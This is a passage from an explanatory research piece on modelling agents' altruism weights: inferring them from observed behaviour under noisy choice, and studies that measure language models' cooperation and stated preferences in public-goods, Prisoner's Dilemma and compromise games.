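(The figures assume that agents choose one action or the other. If they can also randomise, similarity and Kantian preferences need 2/3 in the first column.)

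In the last column, all four thresholds are the same. If selfish agents with δ = 0.6 use grim trigger, a weight of 0.6 correctly predicts, for every cost and benefit, whether they keep cooperating. They will give up 1 for the other to gain 2, but not 2 for the other to gain 3. The weight summarizes their behavior well as long as an observer sees only games of this kind between agents that keep meeting.

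An altruism weight can summarize Kantian agents' behavior exactly in larger games too. Alger and Weibull describe a public good game in which each agent's payoff is the square root of total contributions minus the square of its own contribution. For any number of agents, altruists and Kantians contribute the same amount in equilibrium if the altruists' weight α equals the Kantians' weight κ. With two agents and a weight of 0.5, each contributes about 0.41, compared with 0.31 if they are selfish.

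But this holds only while the other agent contributes the same amount. If the other contributes nothing, the altruist raises its contribution to 0.52 and the Kantian to 0.45. If the other contributes 2, the altruist cuts back to 0.25 and the Kantian only to 0.37. The altruist responds more strongly because it considers only how much good an extra unit does, which depends on what the other has given, while the Kantian is partly guided by what would be best if both gave the same.

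The fitted weight also fails to predict repeated play when the payoffs follow a different pattern. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a weight of 0.6 implies defecting against a cooperator, but selfish agents with δ = 0.6 can keep cooperating. Even where all the thresholds agree, an altruist with a high enough weight keeps cooperating after a single defection, whereas an agent using grim trigger stops for good.

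A designer can use a fitted weight to predict how delivery robots will treat each other while the same robots share the same streets every day. She can't rely on the weight if she sends one of them to a city where it will meet each robot only once, since it may have cooperated only because it expected to meet the others again. She could test this beforehand by telling the robot that an encounter is the last and seeing whether it still cooperates.

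## Can weights be inferred from behaviour, and do language models have stable ones?

An agent that helps another may place a positive weight on the other's payoff, or it may benefit from the act itself. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers set the payoffs in money or points, so they only had to estimate the weight. Someone watching agents at work doesn't know the payoffs, and has to infer both what each agent receives and the weight it places on the others' payoffs from the same choices.

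### Two explanations for one helpful act

Suppose a delivery robot can clear a path for another robot. Clearing the path changes the first robot's own payoff by x, which is negative if the job only takes up time and positive if the designer happened to reward tidying. The other robot gains 2. For the first robot, the advantage of clearing the path over leaving it is

D = x + 2α

Even an observer who knows D has one equation with two unknowns, α and the robot's own payoff from the work. If D is 0.5, the robot may be an altruist with α = 0.5 that loses 0.5 by doing the work, or a selfish robot that receives 0.5 for doing it.

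The observer can estimate D from how often the robot clears the path, given an assumption about its mistakes. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann choice rule, under which the robot clears the path with probability

1/(1 + e^(−ηD))

Here η is the robot's precision. At η = 0 the robot chooses at random, and at very high η it almost always takes the better option. With η = 1 and D = 0.5, it clears the path 62 per cent of the time.

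Now suppose a larger robot would gain 4 from a clear path, and the first robot clears the path for it 82 per cent of the time. This means D = 1.5, which gives a second equation:

x + 2α = 0.5

x + 4α = 1.5

The solution is α = 0.5 and x = −0.5. A selfish robot rewarded for tidying would have cleared the path equally often for both partners.

This calculation assumes that the robot puts the same weight on both partners. Without that assumption, the figures also fit a robot that loses nothing by clearing the path (x = 0) and puts a weight of 0.25 on the smaller robot and 0.375 on the larger one. Two partners are enough to find a constant weight but not to check that it is constant. A third partner that gains 6 provides a check, because a robot with a constant weight should clear the path for that partner 92 per cent of the time. If the robot does so only half the time, no single weight fits.

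### Why one group of agents is not enough

The observer in this example knew how much each partner gained. Villin and Dimitrakakis study a harder case, in which the observer sees only what each agent does in each situation and must infer everyone's payoffs as well as their weights. In their model, an agent's payoff depends on the situation and its own action. Each agent applies the Boltzmann rule to its total future subjective utility and correctly anticipates how the others behave. This is a quantal response equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium for agents that make mistakes.

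With only one group of agents, the payoffs stay ambiguous even if the observer already knows the weights. To see why, attach an arbitrary number φ(s) to every situation s, and add δφ(next situation) − φ(current situation) to the agent's payoff at each step, where δ is again the value of the next step relative to the current one. Over a whole episode, the additions come to

[δφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + δ[δφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … = −φ(s₀)

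Everything cancels except a term for the starting situation, which the agent can't influence. If we ignore discounting, a chef who earns a bonus on reaching the stove and pays it back on leaving will cook exactly as before. Researchers who see only her behaviour can't tell whether she receives these payments.

Watching the same chef with a different partner helps, because the results of her actions depend partly on the partner. If she heads for the stove, one partner might let her through while another blocks her. A set of bonuses and penalties that cancels out with the first partner generally won't with the second, so the observer can rule it out.

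Suppose groups of n agents form from a pool of n + 1, and an observer sees each agent in two different groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the observer can then recover every weight exactly, and every payoff up to an added constant, if and only if the groups satisfy a mathematical condition on how actions lead from one situation to the next. They explain this condition as requiring agents to behave meaningfully differently in the two groups. Three groups can be enough. For example, if agents work in pairs, the observer can watch three agents in all three pairings.

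The proof rules out two ways a wrong weight could go unnoticed. Suppose the observer overestimates an agent's weight. To explain the same behaviour, the observer must offset the extra concern for others. Adjusting the estimate of the agent's own payoffs can't do this, because those payoffs stay the same from group to group while the required offset varies. The observer also can't assume that the partners' payoffs are smaller, because the partners' own choices reveal how large those payoffs are.

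That last step replaces an assumption about how agents' payoffs compare with one about how their precision compares. Jevons's difficulty was that behaviour need not reveal the scale of an agent's payoffs. Under the Boltzmann rule, an observer who knows the agent's precision can infer that scale, because an agent with larger payoffs at stake picks the better option more consistently. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume for simplicity that all agents have the same precision, and their proof takes that precision as known. If a selfish partner is actually twice as precise as the observer thinks, the observer will conclude that the partner's payoffs are twice as large as they are, and that an agent that puts a weight of 0.5 on those payoffs puts only 0.25 on them.

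### Tests with simulated agents

To use this result on limited data, Villin and Dimitrakakis first estimate how each group behaves, then search for payoffs and weights under which the Boltzmann rule would produce behaviour close to that estimate. They compare this two-step method with a direct method that assumes the agents are in exact equilibrium.

In the main test, groups of three agents, drawn from a pool of four, played randomly generated games with 512 situations and five actions. Their weights on each other agent could be anywhere from −2.5 to 2.5. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four possible groups. A second test used a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, in which two of three chefs work each shift. One chef earns points for cooking, one for delivering dishes and one for both, and their weights lie between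 −0.25 and 0. An error of 1 in the table is what random guessing would produce:

| | One group | Several groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random games: weights, two-step method | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Random games: weights, direct method | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| Kitchen: weights, two-step method | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Kitchen: payoffs, two-step method | 0.225 | 0.016 |

Observing several groups improved inference in every case, but the direct method did surprisingly well with only one. The simulated agents followed exactly the rule this method assumes. The method also starts with assumptions about which payoffs are likely, which can help choose between payoffs that behaviour alone can't distinguish. The direct method was less reliable in games with four agents, where inference from one group was extremely difficult and observing five different groups helped a lot, but adding groups left fewer recordings of each.

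Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an artificial partner that maximised the inferred payoffs, using a weight they chose, while the remaining chef acted selfishly. When the payoffs were inferred from all three pairings, a higher weight helped the remaining chef almost exactly as it would have with the true payoffs. When they came from an existing method that learns from one group, a higher weight did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse. Giving an agent a larger weight on someone's payoff won't correct a designer's mistake about what that person wants.

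The researchers gave the simulated agents constant weights, so the experiments show that the method can find a constant weight if one exists, but not whether people or language models have one.

### What a constant weight predicts for a language model

Researchers who test language models usually state the payoffs in the prompt, which removes much of the ambiguity. Some ambiguity remains because a model may have learned to pick whatever sounds kind, regardless of who benefits. In the robot example, this tendency would be part of x.

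If a model has a constant weight, researchers should find the same value in every game, with every partner and at every payoff scale, however the situation is worded. An instruction such as "care only about your own payoff" may change the weight itself, not just the wording, so the prediction then applies to the model with that instruction.

Payoff scale needs some care. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten makes no difference to an agent that always picks the better option, but it can make a large difference to a noisy one. Take a single Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs are penalties: 2 each if both cooperate, 6 each if both defect, and 10 for a lone cooperator while the defector gets 0. For an agent that expects cooperation, the advantage of cooperating is 8α − 2. With a precision of 1, the Boltzmann rule predicts these rates of cooperation:

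| Penalties multiplied by | α = 0 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 12% | 88% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

The weight is constant in each column although the behaviour changes, so a change in cooperation across scales doesn't by itself show that the weight has changed. But if the agent's expectations stay the same, its cooperation rate can only move away from 50 per cent as the payoffs grow, not across it. Likewise, if one agent is more altruistic than another, noise can hide the difference between them but can't reverse it.

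### Different weights in tasks and in games

The most direct estimates of weights come from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026). The study tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, three recent open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters. Its formula weights the agent's own payoff by 1 − p and its partner's by p, which is equivalent to α = p/(1 − p). The formula also includes terms for the gap between the two payoffs and for environmental outcomes.

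Abels and colleagues estimate preferences and mistakes together, because mistakes can look like altruism. Suppose each token that a model contributes to a common fund returns 0.4 to the model and gives 0.8 to its partner. Each token then lowers the model's own payoff by 0.6, so the model should contribute everything if its weight α is above 0.75 and nothing if it is below. A model that picks at random from 0 to 10 tokens contributes five on average. If researchers treated this as a deliberate choice, they would have to conclude that the model was indifferent, with α exactly 0.75. The model of mistakes that Abels and colleagues use includes random variation, short-sighted planning, discounting of later rounds, a habit of repeating the previous action, and occasional choices that ignore the payoffs.

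Each language model played three games against a scripted partner whose rule appeared in the prompt:

- **Public goods game:** contributions lower a player's own payoff and raise the partner's, as in the example above.
- **Collective-risk game:** both players may lose part of what they keep if they contribute too little between them.
- **Common-pool game:** both draw on a shared stock that they can deplete.

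Each game had 500 scenarios, which lasted one to five rounds and varied in payoffs, partners and environmental effects. The same models also completed 15 separate choice tasks, many of them standard tests from economics and psychology, such as dividing money with someone else.

When not told what to value, the models behaved very differently in the two settings. In the separate tasks, all three models weighted their own payoff and the other party's about equally (α = 1). In all three games, their weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. Concern about the payoff gap was near zero in both settings, so inequity aversion doesn't explain the difference.

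A failure to plan ahead doesn't explain the mismatch between the tasks and the games either. Abels and colleagues used the estimates from the separate tasks to predict the last round of each game, where there is nothing left to plan for, and all three models still received more than predicted in all three games. This may be because the models treated a scripted partner as part of the game, but the recipient in a division task as somebody who would benefit. The experiment can't test this, because the tasks and the games differ in many other ways.

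A high payoff for the partner is poor evidence of altruism. In the collective-risk and common-pool games, partners often did fairly well even though the estimated weight was near zero. A selfish player contributes in the first game to avoid a shared loss, and limits how much it takes in the second because the stock yields less when both players take a lot. Its partner benefits in both cases.

Abels and colleagues fitted a model to a language model's choices in one game and used it to predict the language model's choices in another. When the language model had been instructed to value particular outcomes, these predictions were usually at least as accurate as assuming that it would follow its instructions perfectly. This is some evidence of stability, but the predictions also used habits and mistakes estimated from the first game, so the weight alone may not explain their accuracy.

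The instructions had a large effect. In the games, the models placed an average share of 0.05 on the partner's payoff when told to consider only their own, and 0.93 when told to consider only the partner's. These averages correspond to α values of about 0.05 and 13. A weight measured without instructions is therefore a poor predictor of what the same model will do when a user tells it whose interests to serve.

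The study used only one description of each game and one wording of each instruction, so we can't tell from it whether a paraphrase would change the estimates. Its formula also can't represent general spite, because p can't be negative. It allows only a preference for a larger gap, which makes an agent want its partner to get less when the agent is ahead and more when the agent is behind. The formula would therefore fit a model with a constant negative weight badly, and the estimate of p for that model could be near zero, as if it were selfish.

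Other researchers estimate preferences from division tasks alone. Abels and colleagues cite Cook and colleagues, who infer the strength of language models' inequity aversion this way. Such estimates may describe how a model divides money when asked to, but the gap between models' behaviour in division tasks and in games is a reason not to use them to predict how it will play.

### Compromise between pairs of agents

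The models in that study played against scripts. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) had language-model agents play each other and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task. Each player chose one of nine locations. Locations further forward offered a larger reward but a greater risk of attack by a predator, which players had to learn from experience. Players spent 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner. The pair ended up at the midpoint of their two choices, and both received the same payoff.

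All 800 agents in the main experiment were copies of Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024. Okada and colleagues told some to favour bold choices (the "risky" persona), some to treat risk and safety about equally ("neutral") and some to pick the best average payoff ("averse", so called because this group turned out to be the most cautious). They then estimated a number w for each agent, where an agent with w = 0 ignores its partner and one with w = 1 goes wherever it expects its partner to go.

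| | Typical distance between the partners' choices when alone | Average w |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| **All Llama agents** | 2.0 | 0.21 |
| **Risky with risky** | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| **Averse with neutral** | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| **Risky with neutral** | 2.9 | 0.00 |
| **Risky with averse** | 4.0 | 0.12 |

Okada and colleagues describe w as a social weight in an "other-regarding" model, but it measures how far an agent moves towards its partner's expected choice, whatever this does to the partner's payoff, so it isn't α. Since both players always receive the same payoff here, any α above −1 would leave their choices unchanged.

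A negative w does not necessarily mean spite either. Suppose a selfish agent thinks location 5 is best and expects its partner to choose 3. It should choose 7, so that the midpoint is 5. The fitted model would give this agent a negative w because it moved away from its partner, although it was only trying to get them both to location 5. About a quarter of the Llama agents had a negative w.

If w were a fixed trait of the model, it should vary little between pairings, but the averages in the table range from 0.00 to 0.39. The pairs that started close together have the higher estimates. Agents may compromise more with partners like themselves, or these estimates may just be less reliable. When two agents already prefer nearly the same location, following one's own preference looks much like following the partner's, so w is hard to estimate from their choices. The estimates also varied most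 from agent to agent in these pairs. Because the averages combine both members of each pair, they don't show whether the same kind of agent behaved differently with different partners.

In one respect, the Llama agents behaved more like agents with a fixed weight than people did. People moved about 0.37 of a location towards their partner for each location that separated them, and moved further if the partner had just come towards them. The agents moved only 0.08 per location of separation and showed no detectable response to the partner's last move. Both groups compromised on average, so the averages alone would not have shown this difference.

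### Payoff scale, personas and language

Unlike these two studies, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) varied the units of an otherwise identical game. The researchers multiplied all the penalties from the example above (0, 2, 6 and 10) by one of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. Five commercial models each played ten-round games against a copy of themselves, knowing when the game would end. The prompt, in one of five languages, told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". This produced 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

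The first column of results gives each model's lowest and highest average cooperation rates across the ten scales. The other two show how much more often agents cooperated when told they were cooperative than when told they were selfish, in percentage points:

| Model | Cooperation rate | Effect of persona, multiplier of 0.1 or less | Effect of persona, multiplier of 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
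| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation changed with scale by more than chance would explain. Han and colleagues measured cooperation rates, not weights, but their results can be used to test whether noise around a constant weight could have caused these changes.

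Noise around fixed weights probably can't explain the behaviour of Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite, because the difference between the personas changed sign between large and small payoffs for both models. If the cooperative persona gives a model the higher weight at large payoffs, noise could shrink the difference at small payoffs but couldn't reverse it.

Grok fails a different test, because it mostly defected at the smallest payoffs and mostly cooperated at ordinary and large ones. A mixture of altruistic and selfish agents with fixed weights can't explain this, even though half the agents had each persona. If 91 per cent of choices are cooperative at one scale, at least 82 per cent must come from agents that lean towards cooperating, since noisy agents that lean towards defecting cooperate less than half the time. Agents that lean towards cooperating do so at least half the time at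 any scale, so the overall rate should never fall below 41 per cent, but Grok's fell to 27 per cent.

Both arguments assume that scale doesn't affect what an agent expects of its partner. It might in a ten-round game, because a few random early defections can lead both players to expect more defection. Comparing only the first rounds would largely avoid this problem. Players might still start with different expectations at different scales, but then their behaviour would depend on more than a weight and a level of noise.

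Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona at every scale, which is strange if "selfish" lowers a model's weight on its partner. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, so some models may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police, which in the usual version of the story means betraying one's partner. Han and colleagues say the data don't show why. Whatever the cause, an instruction that sounds like it should raise the weight may not make an agent treat its partner better.

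Han and colleagues consider several explanations for the effect of scale. The story and persona stay the same while the penalties shrink, so they may influence the model more when the penalties are small. Numbers below 1 are also rarer in text than whole numbers, and models split them into tokens differently. Each developer's training may also have a different effect. Finally, models may have learned from human writing that stakes matter, and may apply that lesson in a distorted form. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

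Within each model, the effect of scale was also about twice as large in some languages as in others. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, because the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told agents to maximise a reward.

Averaging over the five models would have hidden much of this variation. Some models cooperated more as payoffs grew and others cooperated less, so the combined cooperation rate varied by 15 percentage points across payoff scales, less than the rates of three of the five models. A weight estimated from several models together could therefore look stable even if none of them had a stable weight.

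### Models trained to have a preference

Developers can also try to give a model a preference through training instead of a prompt. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models towards selfish or Kantian preferences. A model with a Kantian preference would be a useful test for the methods in this section, because in some games it would make the same choices as an altruist.

In the public goods game, each token lowers the giver's payoff and raises the partner's by fixed amounts. In such games, as the previous section showed, altruists and Kantians cooperate at the same threshold. A method that estimates α would therefore assign α = 0.5 to a Kantian with κ = 0.5.

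The collective-risk game can tell them apart. Suppose each player has 10 tokens, both lose 90 per cent of what they keep unless their contributions reach 10, and the partner is known to contribute nothing. The two agents value their options as follows:

| Contribution | Altruist, α = 0.5 | Kantian, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 |

The altruist contributes all 10 tokens, which saves its partner's 10 but leaves the altruist with nothing. The Kantian contributes 5, because that would be enough if its partner did the same. The total falls short, so both players suffer the loss. Someone who had estimated a weight of 0.5 from the public goods game would wrongly expect the Kantian to contribute everything.

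### Which models and partners remain untested

None of these estimates comes from the most capable models of late 2026. Okada and colleagues tested a single model from 2024, Abels and colleagues tested mid-sized models, and several of the models in the payoff-scaling experiment are their developers' smaller, cheaper versions. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes and respond less to the units in a prompt, which would make a constant weight easier to detect if it had one. It may also distinguish more finely between partners and situations, in which case a single number would describe it less well.

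The evidence on play between AI agents is narrower still. Han and colleagues never paired two different models, and Okada and colleagues paired Llama only with Llama. A model's weight on a copy of itself may differ from its weight on another developer's model. In the experiments with similarity scores, most models cooperated with partners they believed to be similar and defected against the rest, which suggests that at least their behaviour would differ between the two cases. One could test this by having each model play several others, with the same payoffs at two or three scales. If a weight estimated from some pairings predicted behaviour in the rest, that would be much better evidence of a stable weight than any single cooperation rate.
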